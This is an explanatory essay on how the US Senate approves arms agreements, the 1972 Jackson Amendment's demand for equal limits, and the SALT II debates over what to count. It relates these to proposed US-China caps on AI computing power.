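# The US Senate's insistence on equal numbers in arms control, and what it means for limits on AI computing power

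## How the United States approves arms agreements, and what they count

In arms control, rival states agree to limit the weapons they build, keep or test. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated for decades over the long-range nuclear weapons they aimed at each other. The American president negotiates such agreements, but Congress, and above all the Senate, decides whether most of them take effect. In 1972 Congress asked that no future treaty on long-range nuclear weapons set lower limits for the United States than for the Soviet Union, a request named after Senator Henry Jackson. A proposal for the United States and China to limit the computing power used for artificial intelligence would raise similar questions about which country would have the higher limit and whether the Senate would accept that.

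### Three routes to a binding agreement

International lawyers call any binding agreement between states a treaty, but American usage is narrower. *International Law and Agreements* (Mulligan 2023), a guide written for Congress, uses the word only for an agreement that two-thirds of the Senate has approved and the president has then ratified. Almost every other binding agreement the United States makes is an executive agreement, and scholars estimate that these make up more than 90% of the total. Arms control is one of the few fields where presidents have traditionally used treaties.

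A treaty goes first to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, which can recommend approval, recommend rejection or do nothing. Unlike a bill, which dies at the end of each two-year Congress, a treaty stays before the Senate until senators dispose of it or send it back, as the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Consideration of Treaties* (2026) explains. If the treaty reaches the floor, senators vote on a "resolution of ratification". Despite the name, the Senate only gives its advice and consent. The president then decides whether to ratify the treaty.

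A treaty needs the approval of two-thirds of the senators present and voting. When all 100 vote, that means 67, so 34 senators can block a treaty that the other 66 support. Absences can change the outcome. If one of the 34 opponents misses the vote, the treaty passes 66 to 33, and if only 90 senators vote, 31 can block it. But the Senate holds final votes on major treaties when most members are available, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Treaties and Other International Agreements* (2001), so in practice it takes about 34 senators to block one.

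The pivotal senator is the one whose vote would complete the two-thirds majority, and usually belongs to the party opposing the president. A president whose party holds 55 seats, and who keeps all 55 votes, still needs 12 senators from the other party, and so has to persuade the twelfth most willing of them. Presidents and Senate leaders can count votes in advance, and they often avoid a vote they expect to lose. The same 2001 study found that in recent years the Senate had almost always left unwanted treaties pending rather than reject them in public.

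The route through both houses has a lower threshold. Congress passes a law approving an executive agreement, either before or after the president concludes it, and lawyers call the result a congressional-executive agreement. In 1972 the Nixon administration used this route for one of the two agreements from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) with Moscow and the treaty route for the other. The Department of State (1972) recommended sending the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which restricted defences against missiles, to the Senate alone. It recommended sending the Interim Agreement, a five-year freeze on launchers for offensive missiles, to both houses. It reasoned that the Interim Agreement was limited in scope and duration and was only a placeholder for a fuller treaty. U.S. Congress (1972) approved the freeze in a joint resolution that became law on 30 September and includes the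 request for no lower American limits.

A joint resolution needs only a simple majority in each house, which in the Senate means 51 votes rather than the 67 needed for a treaty. The practical advantage today is smaller, because opponents can usually prolong debate until 60 senators vote to end it, and the president must also win a majority in the House of Representatives.

Finally, a president can act alone, through a sole executive agreement. *The Duma-Senate Logjam on Arms Control* (Bunn and Rhinelander, 1997) gives three arms control examples with Moscow: the 1963 "hot line" between the two capitals, the 1972 rules to stop ships and aircraft harassing each other at sea, and the 1988 agreement to give notice of missile launches. These measures are useful, but none requires either country to give up weapons. Sole executive agreements also have a weaker legal footing. Mulligan considers it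 unclear whether courts would give effect to one if Congress objected and the president's own constitutional authority was doubtful.

### The statute of 1961

None of those three examples limits arsenals, because the Arms Control and Disarmament Act of 1961 forbids the executive branch to commit to reducing or limiting American armed forces or armaments without a treaty or further legislation from Congress. The provision, now section 2573 of Title 22 of the US Code, covers only "militarily significant" limits, a threshold Congress added in 1994. Bunn and Rhinelander quote the newer wording as if it dated from 1961, but the older text had no exception for small limits, so the law in force during the SALT years was, as written, stricter than the law today.

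The statute allows approval by either treaty or joint resolution, though some senators would like it to allow only treaties. Mulligan notes that when the Senate consented to several arms control treaties in the 1990s, it declared that it would consider militarily significant limits only as treaties. That declaration records the Senate's position but didn't repeal the statute's provision for further legislation, and the Interim Agreement remains a precedent for using it.

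A president can also avoid the approval requirement by making a pledge that doesn't "obligate" the United States. In 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its shorter-range nuclear weapons from Europe and dismantle more than 3,000 warheads, and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev announced matching steps. Neither man signed anything. Bunn and Rhinelander conclude that these pledges didn't violate the 1961 act, because they obligated nobody. They also report a drawback. A few years later, a Pentagon official judged that Russia had made far less progress than the United States and probably had about ten times as many shorter-range nuclear weapons left.

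Written political commitments, which bind governments in honour but not in law, avoid the statute in the same way. But since a 2022 amendment, according to the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026), the State Department must send Congress the text of non-binding instruments that could significantly affect foreign policy. The amendment exempts those made under the authority of the Defense Department or the intelligence agencies, which is a large exception for arms control.

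### What the Senate can attach

Senators who dislike part of a treaty can attach terms to their consent instead of voting no. The legal force of these terms varies widely, and the Congressional Research Service's *Reservations, Understandings, Declarations, and Other Conditions to Treaties* (2022) sorts them by effect.

A reservation changes the United States' obligations under a treaty without changing the text. For instance, when the Senate approved a treaty restricting incendiary weapons, it reserved the right to use them where that would reduce civilian casualties. In a treaty between two countries, the other country has to accept the change, so a reservation can reopen terms the negotiators thought were settled.

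A condition, in the narrower sense, usually requires the president to do something at home, such as certify a fact, write a report or consult a committee. A president who ratifies the treaty also accepts the condition. Bunn and Rhinelander describe one from START II, a 1993 treaty with Russia on long-range nuclear weapons. If the Russian parliament failed to approve START II, the president had to consult the Senate and submit a finding that cuts served the national interest before cutting American forces below the previous treaty's level.

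A simple majority of the Senate can attach a reservation or condition to a treaty, but approving the treaty with those terms takes two-thirds. Fifty-one senators can therefore add a term that loses the treaty some of the 67 votes it needs, or one that the other country will refuse.

A "sense of Congress" statement is much weaker. It expresses an opinion and has no force of law, even in a bill that the president signs, according to the Congressional Research Service's *"Sense of" Resolutions and Provisions* (2016). Foreign governments still read such statements closely for signs of where American policy is heading. The 1972 request for equal limits was a statement of this kind, so a president could lawfully have ignored it, but 34 senators might then have voted against a later treaty and blocked it.

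### What arms agreements count

The parties to an arms agreement must agree on what to count before they can set equal limits. The SALT agreements relied on each side's own satellites and other intelligence to check compliance, without inspectors on the other's soil, and this favoured counting large objects that a satellite can see. The main unit was the delivery vehicle, meaning a missile or aircraft able to carry nuclear weapons between continents. The clearest definitions are in the *Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (1979), usually called SALT II.

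- **Land-based missiles.** An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) has a range above 5,500 kilometres, which the negotiators took as the shortest distance between the north-eastern edge of the continental United States and the north-western edge of the continental Soviet Union. What the treaty actually counts is launchers, such as the underground silos that hold the missiles.
- **Submarine-launched missiles.** The count covers launchers on any nuclear-powered submarine, plus launchers for modern ballistic missiles on submarines of any other type.
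- **Heavy bombers.** The treaty names the American B-52 and B-1 and the Soviet Tupolev-95 and Myasishchev, then adds any future aircraft able to do a similar job. It also counts bombers that carry cruise missiles with a range above 600 kilometres.

Two further measures deal with what a missile carries. MIRVs (multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles) are warheads that share one missile but can each be aimed at a different target. A missile with MIRVs can look just like one without from the outside, so SALT II counted launchers by type. Once either side had tested a type of missile with MIRVs, every launcher of the type built for it counted as a MIRV launcher, whatever it actually held. Throw-weight is the combined weight of a missile's warheads, the mechanism that releases and aims them, and any decoys or other aids for getting past defences. It limits how many warheads a missile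 can carry and how large they can be.

### Equal on one measure, unequal on another

On any given measure, a country has superiority if it has clearly more than its rival, inferiority if it has clearly less, and parity if the two are roughly equal. The choice of measure matters a great deal. In an invented example, Force A puts three small warheads on each missile, while Force B puts one very large warhead on each of its bigger missiles.

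| Measure | Force A | Force B |
|---|---|---|
| Missiles | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Warheads | 3,000 | 1,000 |
| Total throw-weight | 1,000 tonnes | 4,000 tonnes |

The two forces have the same number of missiles, but Force A has three times the warheads and Force B has four times the payload, so each government can truthfully tell its legislature that it is behind. These ratios can also change. If B learns to make warheads as small as A's, each of its missiles could carry twelve, and B would have 12,000 warheads without building any new missiles.

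The real forces of 1972 were uneven in the same way. The State Department's history, *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*, reports that the Soviet Union had around 1,500 land-based missiles, up from about 1,000 when the talks began in 1969. The United States had had 1,054 since 1967, plus another 656 missiles on submarines. Some Soviet missiles also had very large throw-weight. But the United States was ahead in long-range bombers and, because it was fitting MIRVs to its missiles, in warheads. American senators and Soviet generals could therefore both find evidence that their own side was behind.

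SALT II dealt with part of this through equal aggregates, which set the same limit on each side's total delivery vehicles and let each side choose its own mix of them. The limit was 2,400 for each side, falling to 2,250 from the start of 1981. Forces A and B would both be well under it, so it would not require either side to reduce the differences between them.

### Counting computing power

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run AI models. It can be measured as equipment, in specialised chips, or as work done, in arithmetic operations. The number of operations a set of chips can perform depends on how long they run. For example, ten thousand chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second, kept fully busy, would take about 116 days to complete a training run of 10^26 operations.

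A compute cap is an agreed ceiling on this quantity. A per-run cap limits the operations used to train any one model, while a national cap limits a country's total, measured either in chips owned or in operations performed over a year. If one country had ten times as many chips as another, an equal per-run cap would let it carry out ten of the largest permitted runs in the time the other country needed for one. An equal national cap set at the smaller country's level would require the first country to switch off nine chips in ten. Both caps set equal limits, but as with missiles and warheads, the choice of measure determines which country has to give something up.

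A rule against inferiority, like the one Congress asked for in 1972, rules out only a lower ceiling for the United States. Either kind of equal compute cap would satisfy its wording. But a country that is ahead would be giving up superiority for parity, and the 1972 request does not address whether senators should agree to that. A narrowing lead might make them more willing, since an equal limit would take less away, or less willing, if they see a rival closing in and want to keep whatever margin is left.

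## The Jackson Amendment of 1972

The request for equal limits grew out of the Interim Agreement, which President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed in Moscow on 26 May 1972. The agreement was a freeze that left the Soviet Union with more missile launchers than the United States. Most senators were willing to accept this for five years, but they spent that summer arguing about whether a permanent treaty could also leave the Soviet Union with more launchers.

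### The unequal ceilings

Ernest Hollings, a South Carolina Democrat who opposed the agreement, listed its limits in the Congressional Record (1972), the official transcript of debates in Congress. The United States could have 1,054 land-based intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union 1,618. Up to 313 of the Soviet missiles could be of a very large type that the United States did not have. The United States could also have 44 submarines with 710 missiles, and the Soviet Union 62 submarines with 950.

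Neither country could reach both of its ceilings at once, so adding these figures together, which gives 1,764 for the United States and 2,568 for the Soviet Union, overstates what each was allowed. The United States started with 656 submarine launchers, and William Van Cleave (1972), in *Military Implications of the Treaty on the Limitations of Antiballistic Missile Systems*, put the Soviet starting point at 740. To go above its starting point, a country had to retire one older launcher for each new one it put to sea. Replacement changed the mix of launchers but not the total, as the table shows for the case where all the retired launchers are land-based.

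| Launchers allowed | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Land-based, no replacement | 1,054 | 1,618 |
| Submarine, no replacement | 656 | 740 |
| Total | 1,710 | 2,358 |
| Land-based, full replacement | 1,000 | 1,408 |
| Submarine, full replacement | 710 | 950 |
| Total | 1,710 | 2,358 |

Either way, the Soviet Union could have 648 more launchers than the United States, or about 38% more. A Baltimore Sun editorial, reprinted in the Congressional Record for 11 August, gave a different Soviet total of 2,130. All these totals leave out bombers, which the agreement did not limit.

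The gap was recent, because the Soviet Union had kept building missiles throughout the talks while the United States added no launchers. Van Cleave, who had advised the American delegation during the talks, told the Senate Armed Services Committee on 25 July that a freeze in November 1969, when the talks began, would have left the United States slightly ahead. In August 1970, according to press reports he cited, the American side proposed equal ceilings. By May 1972 it had accepted ceilings lower than the Soviet Union's.

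### The administration's defence

Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, defended these numbers at a White House briefing on 15 June, and senators were still quoting him three months later. He denied that the agreement perpetuated an American disadvantage, arguing that the overall balance favoured the United States once bombers, warheads and the quality of weapons were counted. The Soviet lead in launchers predated the agreement, he said, and the agreement stopped it from growing.

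This second point depends on a forecast. Kissinger wanted critics to ask "where would we be by 1977 without a freeze?" According to Van Cleave, the administration's answer was that the Soviet Union would build another 1,000 land-based missiles in five years and expand its fleet of modern missile submarines to more than 90. The United States had deployed no new missile launchers since the late 1960s, so a freeze on launchers would stop the Soviet Union from adding more while barely restricting the United States.

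The agreement also did not restrict American work on MIRVs. Kissinger claimed a two-to-one lead in warheads and expected it to last the whole five years, even if the Soviet Union started deploying its own MIRVs. As he described it, the freeze stopped competition in mass missile production, where the Soviet Union did best, but allowed competition in technology, where the United States was ahead.

Van Cleave doubted the forecast. Officials had predicted for years that Soviet construction would soon level off, but now predicted that it would race ahead. Their comparison also assumed that the United States would not respond, although Nixon had suggested that without an agreement he would spend an extra $15 billion a year. Nobody can settle this dispute, because the freeze took effect. But even if the forecast was right, it justified unequal numbers only for the five years it covered.

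The administration's own officials had reservations about what would come after those five years. On 9 May, before the signing, the American delegation formally warned that "U.S. supreme interests could be jeopardized" if no fuller agreement followed within five years, and that the United States would then have to withdraw. The defence secretary, Melvin Laird, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff said they could accept the agreement only if Congress paid for new weapons, including the B-1 bomber and a new missile submarine, later called Trident. This was a side payment, something granted to win votes for an agreement. It won over at least one senator, the Rhode Island Democrat John Pastore, who told colleagues that he could support the freeze because he had voted for the Trident and the B-1.

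Others thought that continuing to build up offensive weapons defeated the purpose of arms control. In the Congressional Record for 3 August, Edmund Muskie of Maine complained that the Senate was taking up arms control right after a military spending bill that continued this build-up. He said past agreements had often just sped up the arms race in whatever they failed to limit.

### Jackson's case

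Henry Jackson, a Democrat from Washington state, voted reliably with liberals on domestic policy and was deeply sceptical of the Soviet Union. He objected to carrying the Interim Agreement's numbers over into the permanent treaty that the two governments were about to negotiate, though he did not try to defeat the agreement itself. A "tolerable basis for an interim agreement", he said, "would be intolerable as the basis for a treaty".

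He reasoned that a treaty could fix the number of launchers for decades but could not preserve a technological lead. If the 1972 totals had become permanent, American MIRVs would at first have made up for the missing 648 launchers. But the Soviet Union would have been free to develop MIRVs too. By one senator's estimate, its missiles had four or five times the total throw-weight of American missiles, so it could eventually have fit more warheads on each missile than the United States could. The United States would then have lost the advantage that made its lower ceiling tolerable, and the ceiling would still have prevented it from building more launchers to catch up.

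Recent history supported his argument. Hollings reminded the Senate that American officials had misjudged how soon the Soviet Union would catch up on the atomic bomb, the hydrogen bomb and nuclear submarines. In 1965 they had also expected that the Soviets would not compete in the number of strategic weapons at all.

Jackson also had a precedent in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which the Senate had already approved. It allowed both countries the same number of defensive sites, interceptors and radars. Jackson said the Soviet negotiators had insisted on equal numbers, and he wanted the same rule for offensive weapons.

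Launchers were also easier to check. American satellites could count silos and submarines, but the United States had no way to know how accurate or reliable a Soviet missile was, or how many warheads it carried. If a treaty allowed the Soviets extra launchers to offset better American technology, neither government could verify that the trade was still fair a few years later.

That left the American aircraft in Europe and on carriers, many of which could carry nuclear weapons to Soviet territory. Jackson refused to count them. He argued that only "perhaps a few tens" of the aircraft in Europe could survive a Soviet attack and reach Soviet targets. The United States could also lose its overseas bases, as it recently had in France and Libya. And these aircraft existed mainly to defend allies, who would not take part in negotiations between Washington and Moscow.

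Jackson was less convincing on why Moscow would agree. He hoped the Soviets would stop building submarines well short of 62 and dismantle some of their land-based missiles, many of which he considered obsolete. In return he could point only to missile-defence sites that the United States was already giving up.

### The bargain with the White House

The Senate Foreign Relations Committee had sent the Interim Agreement to the floor unanimously and without conditions. According to the Baltimore Sun editorial, the administration had given no hint until then that it would accept Jackson's position on equal numbers. Jackson had also wanted to threaten to abrogate the agreement if the Soviet Union pursued a huge weapons build-up. After he dropped that threat, the White House backed his call for equality. This is a newspaper's account of a private bargain, but the amendment's final text is consistent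 with it, because the text includes a milder warning about the same danger.

The amendment Jackson called up on 14 September has four parts. In the first, Congress supported the delegation's position of 9 May that failing to reach a fuller agreement could jeopardise supreme national interests if American deterrent forces became vulnerable. In the second, it acknowledged that fast-changing technology makes a stable balance hard to keep. In the third, it recognised the principle of equality in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and asked the president to seek a future treaty that would not set lower limits on American "intercontinental strategic forces" than on Soviet ones. In the fourth, it said that the success of arms control depended on a vigorous programme of weapons research and modernisation.

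The request in the third part is the no-inferiority rule. The last part includes the side payment, but only as a general statement of support for research and new weapons.

The White House endorsed this wording but not Jackson's interpretation of it. When Jackson said that the amendment ruled out counting nuclear forces in Europe, Nixon's press secretary, Ronald Ziegler, told reporters on 9 August that the United States "does not endorse that elaboration". He added that the negotiators should settle such questions at the next round of talks. White House representatives also assured William Saxbe, an Ohio Republican, that the amendment would not materially affect future negotiations.

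Senators guessed at different reasons for the administration's position. Muskie thought Nixon wanted to sell the agreement to the right wing of the Republican Party. Pastore believed officials knew they had "picked up the short end" in Moscow and didn't want to admit it. The ambiguity was useful to the White House, which could gain Jackson's support without committing its negotiators to his way of counting.

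### Fulbright's reply

William Fulbright of Arkansas, who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, thought that comparing numbers of launchers ignored the weapons' purpose. He argued that extra missiles added nothing if each country could still destroy the other after being attacked. He cited figures that Robert McNamara, then defence secretary, had given Congress in 1968. McNamara judged that being able to destroy a fifth to a quarter of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry would be enough to deter an attack. Weapons equivalent to 400 megatons would destroy about 76% of Soviet industry if they reached their targets. Four times as much would destroy 77%, though it would kill about 50% more people. On these figures, having 1,618 missiles rather than 1,054 made little difference.

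Sam Ervin, a North Carolina Democrat, answered that the force left after a surprise attack is what counts. He said the United States had the world's greatest navy on the day before Pearl Harbor and practically none the day after. Fulbright replied that the Soviet Union didn't even know where the American submarines were. This was a strong answer in 1972, but it did not rule out that a later breakthrough might make submarines easier to find.

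Some senators also objected that Jackson's equality was not really equal. Frank Church of Idaho compared it to a gold scale on which the United States weighed its intercontinental missiles and bombers but not its aircraft on carriers and at overseas bases. Stuart Symington of Missouri, a former secretary of the Air Force, pointed out that American fighters in Europe could reach Moscow with a single refuelling. He saw no chance that the Soviet Union would sign a treaty that ignored them.

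Muskie predicted that if both countries insisted on matching numbers in every category, either the talks would fail or each would build up wherever it was behind. He also said that if Jackson's interpretation had guided the first round of talks, the Senate would have had no agreement to discuss.

Fulbright was less worried that the amendment would constrain Nixon, who could ignore it, than that Soviet leaders might conclude the United States no longer wanted a deal. Alan Cranston of California had been in Moscow the week before and reported that people there, including American diplomats, were alarmed. He admitted, though, that most of his evidence came from conversations with Americans rather than Soviet officials.

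### The votes of 14 September

The Senate voted 76 to 15 that morning to limit debate. It then defeated three attempts to replace or soften Jackson's text.

| Proposal | Effect | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fulbright | Replace the whole text with support for talks based on "overall equality, parity, and sufficiency" | 38 | 48 |
| Symington | Delete "intercontinental", so that aircraft based overseas would count | 38 | 51 |
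| Muskie | Ask for "overall equality" in nuclear strength in place of the no-inferiority rule | 35 | 55 |
| Jackson | Adopt the amendment, with small changes | 56 | 35 |

The first three proposals would all have allowed the United States to accept fewer launchers in exchange for an advantage elsewhere, a bargain negotiators call offsetting asymmetries. Muskie had a longer version in reserve that explicitly accepted individual inequalities if the overall balance held. Jackson treated the three proposals as one and argued that each would nullify his amendment by making room for permanent Soviet advantages.

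Jackson accepted two small changes. Jacob Javits of New York and Charles Mathias of Maryland, both Republicans, noticed that the draft called for a weapons programme "leading to" a prudent strategic posture, which implied that Nixon had not already achieved one. The phrase became "as required by". Cranston and Robert Taft of Ohio added the words "under present world conditions" to express the hope that the spending would not have to last for ever.

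The 56–35 vote took place on 14 September 1972. The Congressional Record prints the roll call in its proceedings for that day, and Voteview's *92nd Congress > Senate > Vote 824* (1972) gives the same date. Arms control analyst Michael Krepon mistakenly dates the vote to 11 September in Arms Control Wonk's *The Jackson Amendment* (2009).

Both parties split over Jackson's amendment. The Republican leader, Hugh Scott, was its chief co-sponsor, and the Democratic leader, Mike Mansfield, voted against it. Four senators, including Saxbe, voted first for Fulbright's substitute and then for Jackson's amendment. Saxbe said he preferred Fulbright's approach and had voted for Jackson's reluctantly, so that the Senate could move on.

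The agreement itself was never likely to be rejected. Only two senators voted against it, according to Krepon, which matches the debate, where Hollings and James Allen of Alabama said they would vote no. Both had supported Jackson's amendment, and Hollings reasoned that by adopting it the Senate had admitted the agreement was bad. The House had already approved the agreement without reservations, by 328 to 7 according to Fulbright.

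Nixon signed the joint resolution on 30 September, and it became Public Law 92-448. In his *Remarks on Signing a Joint Resolution Approving the Interim Agreement* (1972), he praised the bipartisan support and looked forward to later arms reductions. He did not mention the amendment or the idea of equal numbers.

### What Congress left open

The amendment only "urges and requests", though Hollings wished that it had "the full force and effect of law". It left the Interim Agreement unchanged, so the unequal ceilings took effect as signed.

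Jackson's amendment had force because the Senate could reject the next treaty. The amendment had 44 sponsors before the debate began on 14 September, ten more than the 34 senators needed to block a treaty. Javits called the vote a personal commitment as well as advice to the president, because a senator who asked for equal limits in 1972 would find it awkward to approve unequal ones a few years later. He voted no partly for that reason.

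Still, the 56 senators had not agreed on what they were asking for. The amendment does not define equality or list the weapons that belong to "intercontinental strategic forces". John Stennis of Mississippi, who chaired the Armed Services Committee and co-sponsored the amendment, thought a permanent treaty should balance launchers, warheads, destructive power and the potential for growth. His view was much closer to Muskie's than to Jackson's. Charles Percy, an Illinois Republican, would have preferred the words "overall equality", but found Jackson's wording "sufficiently subject to interpretation" to vote for it.

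The rule also forbids only inequality that favors the Soviet Union. A treaty that allowed each country 2,000 launchers would satisfy it, as would one that allowed the United States 2,000 and the Soviet Union 1,500. The Interim Agreement's totals of 1,710 for the United States and 2,358 for the Soviet Union would not. The reference to the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty suggests parity, but the wording does not forbid American superiority. The rule applies to the number of weapons a treaty permits, whether or not a country builds that many. Ervin explained that the United States need not match the Soviet Union weapon for weapon, so long as it kept the right to do so.

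Because the Soviet Union was ahead in launchers, most of Jackson's supporters saw equal ceilings as a gain. A few remarks in the debate show that senators might have felt differently about equality if the United States had been ahead. Javits did not want to lock himself into parity, because he might decide the following year that he wanted superiority. Hollings read out a 1968 campaign speech in which Nixon attacked the idea of parity and said that it "has done us incalculable damage".

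### Jackson's changing definition

Jackson complained that his opponents' terms were "vague and ill-defined". But his own test changed over the weeks of debate, as the statements Krepon collected show.

- **3 August:** Jackson asked what was wrong with having "the same number of land-based ICBMs and sea-based missiles". He did not mention bombers or the size of missiles.
- **11 August:** Equality now meant equal numbers of launchers, with some allowance for throw-weight.
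- **7 September:** The forces to be balanced were land-based missiles, submarine-launched missiles and intercontinental bombers.
- **14 September:** Clifford Case of New Jersey asked him whether he wanted equality in every type of weapon. Jackson answered that both countries should keep the "freedom to mix the forces", as the Congressional Record shows. Earlier that day he had again said that the count should take account of throw-weight.

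These differences would matter in a negotiation. Suppose a treaty gave each side 2,000 missiles and bombers in any combination, and let the Soviet Union keep its much larger missiles. It would pass the test of equal totals with freedom to mix. But it could fail the test of 3 August, because one side might choose more land-based missiles than the other, and it would probably fail if throw-weight counted. On some points, Jackson's position hardly changed. He always started from the number of launchers, and by August he was already excluding the aircraft based in Europe.

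Krepon thinks the vagueness was deliberate. Jackson knew he could not stop the 1972 agreements, so on Krepon's reading he proposed a "motherhood and apple pie" amendment that few senators could comfortably oppose. It would strengthen the American position in the next talks and let Jackson, as its author, judge whether any later treaty met its standard. He went on to find SALT II badly deficient.

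Krepon infers this plan from Jackson's speeches and from what happened later, and cites no document in which Jackson set it out. The debate suggests a simpler explanation, which may also be true, that the loose wording held his majority together. Stennis wanted to count warheads, Percy wanted overall equality, and the White House wanted to leave aircraft in Europe to the negotiators. If Jackson had written his own definition into the text, he would have risked losing the support of all three. The American negotiators then entered the next round of talks without knowing which kind of equality he would accept.

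## Deciding what must be equal: from the amendment to the Vladivostok ceilings

The second round of SALT opened in Geneva in November 1972, two months after the Senate adopted Jackson's amendment. The amendment had not defined equality, so the American negotiators had to decide which kind to propose. Early in 1973 Kissinger offered his colleagues four options, according to *SALT II*, a chapter of the Pentagon's official history. The two countries could be equal in their ability to strike first, in their ability to strike back, in their numbers of launchers and warheads, or in the destruction they could be sure of inflicting.

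In his first instructions to the delegation, Nixon called for equal numbers of land-based missiles, equal throw-weight, and the freedom to mix weapons. Over the next two years, American officials gave up most of these demands but kept the one for equal totals of missiles and bombers.

### Who was ahead in 1974

Most of the figures below come from Kissinger's briefing of Gerald Ford, who had become president in August, on 7 October 1974. The State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the National Security Council* for that day are in volume XXXIII of *Foreign Relations of the United States*, the government's documentary history.

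| Measure | United States | Soviet Union | Leader and ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land-based and submarine missiles | about 1,700 | about 2,350 | Soviet Union, 1.4 to 1 |
| Heavy bombers | about 450 | about 150 | United States, 3 to 1 |
| Missiles and bombers together | about 2,150 | about 2,500 | Soviet Union, 1.2 to 1 |
| Warheads | – | – | United States, about 2 to 1 |
| Missile throw-weight | 5.5 million lb | about 10 million lb | Soviet Union, 1.8 to 1 |

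The Soviet missile and bomber counts are those Kissinger expected under the Interim Agreement. The throw-weights come from an exchange between Ford and James Schlesinger, the defence secretary, about two future forces, each with 2,500 missiles and bombers. The warhead ratio is the one Kissinger claimed in 1972.

Even a single measure could support very different claims. At the same meeting, Schlesinger warned that the Soviet Union could have 12.5 million pounds of throw-weight against 2 million for the United States, more than six times as much. The lower American figure probably leaves out missiles on submarines.

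Which country was ahead also depended on the year. The State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the National Security Council* for 14 September 1974 record a forecast by William Colby, the director of central intelligence, that the Soviet Union would pass the United States in missile warheads by about 1980. With bomber weapons added, he expected the United States to stay ahead well beyond that date.

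The United States had chosen some of the imbalance. Each of the largest Soviet missiles had about eight times the payload of a Minuteman, the main American land-based missile. Kissinger reminded the meeting that nobody had forced the United States to build small missiles. Schlesinger answered that it had done so partly out of restraint, so that Soviet leaders would not fear an attack on their silos.

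### Equal totals or a trade

Kissinger and the Pentagon fought over these measures from the spring of 1973. Under its instructions for May, the delegation was to propose an equal ceiling of 2,350 delivery vehicles and a provisional freeze on MIRVs for land-based missiles. The Soviet Union had not yet tested a MIRV, so the freeze would have preserved an American lead.

The Pentagon still objected. It wanted Moscow to accept equal totals before agreeing to any MIRV freeze. It also wanted the right to 313 very large missiles, as many as the Soviet Union had, although the United States had none. Admiral Thomas Moorer, who chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Kissinger he preferred equal totals at 2,500 to an agreement that gave the Soviet Union more launchers. In August 1973 the Soviet Union tested its first MIRV, and the chance of a freeze disappeared.

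Kissinger then sought a deal with offsetting advantages, giving the Soviet Union more missiles and the United States more MIRVs. In March 1974 Brezhnev proposed limits of 1,000 Soviet and 1,100 American missiles with MIRVs. Washington refused because those limits would have constrained American programmes but almost no Soviet ones. That summer Nixon offered to extend the Interim Agreement's unequal ceilings to 1979 if Moscow would accept 700 missiles with MIRVs against 1,100 American ones, and Brezhnev refused.

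Kissinger raised the idea of a trade again over breakfast at the Pentagon on 30 August. Schlesinger rejected it at once. The United States had plenty of MIRVs, he argued, but many were on Poseidon submarine missiles, whose small and inaccurate warheads could not destroy a Soviet silo. The Soviet Union was about to put MIRVs on missiles with far more throw-weight. Once those missiles became accurate, a couple of hundred of them might destroy most of the 1,000 Minuteman silos in a surprise attack.

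Destroying Minuteman would still leave American submarines and bombers, as Kissinger and Colby pointed out. Schlesinger worried more narrowly about limited strikes, which Minuteman made possible because crews could retarget it quickly. Without it, a president might have to choose between attacking cities and doing nothing. The military did not fully share this fear. In 1972 the Joint Chiefs had judged a successful strike on Minuteman extremely difficult, if not impossible.

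On this reasoning, throw-weight was the obvious thing to equalise, and officials considered it. Satellite images showed which silos the Soviet Union had rebuilt for its new missiles, and analysts knew roughly how much each type could carry. Two of the new types carried about 7,000 pounds each, so a ceiling of 6 million pounds would allow around 850 of them and nothing else. The United States, at about 4.5 million pounds by Kissinger's count, would not have had to give up anything. Kissinger predicted that Moscow would reject such a proposal because the Soviet Union would have to redesign its whole force to meet a limit that was only nominally equal.

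### The argument in front of Ford

On 7 October Kissinger described a possible trade to Ford. The Soviet Union could have 2,200 missiles and bombers to the United States' 2,000. In return, the United States could have 1,350 missiles with MIRVs to the Soviet Union's 1,050.

Schlesinger told Ford that unequal totals would have little support in Congress and "would violate the Jackson Amendment which requires equal numbers". This overstated the amendment, which only requested that American limits be no lower than Soviet ones. But an American limit of 2,000 against a Soviet limit of 2,200 would have failed even that test. Jackson also had more direct influence. Senior officials regarded him as the key vote on any treaty, according to the Defense Department, and Nixon had let him choose the Joint Chiefs' representative at the talks.

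Schlesinger then argued that once each country had 600 or 700 missiles with MIRVs, another 300 added little. General George Brown, Moorer's successor, agreed, and said the United States had more MIRV capacity than it needed. Kissinger replied that, by the same reasoning, 200 extra Soviet launchers would do little harm. Schlesinger disagreed. He said the launchers would give the Soviet Union more targets for an attacker to hit, and that people would notice them.

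Ford leaned towards Kissinger. He thought voters would understand weapons on targets better than a count of "holes and numbers of bombers", and offered to debate Schlesinger on the floor of Congress. He also doubted the value of a right to build missiles that Congress would not fund. Schlesinger answered that the treaty would last until 1985, and that a later administration might need that right.

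The strongest argument for equal totals was their simplicity. When the council met again on 18 October, Kissinger presented one option on the premise that equal numbers were the most visible and easily perceived measure of balance. According to the National Security Council (1974) minutes, General David Jones, the acting chairman of the Joint Chiefs, warned at the same meeting that the allies counted tanks without considering quality and might count missiles in the same way. A voter or an allied minister could easily see that two totals of 2,400 were equal, but to judge whether 300 MIRVed missiles made up for 200 launchers, they would have to know about payloads, accuracy and targeting, much of which was secret.

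Kissinger (1974), in *Meeting of the National Security Council*, called equal totals "nominal parity". Schlesinger also acknowledged their limits, telling Ford that they would secure a balance of arms but not stability, which he defined as neither side having reason to strike first. Stability needed limits on throw-weight and explosive power, which Moscow would take a long time to accept. Equal totals were easier to understand and quicker to negotiate.

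Fred Iklé, who headed the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, suggested combining equality with a trade by letting each country choose between two packages, one with 2,200 delivery vehicles and 1,050 MIRVed missiles and the other with 2,000 and 1,300. Both countries would have the same rights even if they chose differently, so the plan would have satisfied the no-inferiority rule. The practical flaw was that Schlesinger wanted the United States to take the higher total for the sake of appearances, which he admitted would slow its MIRV programme.

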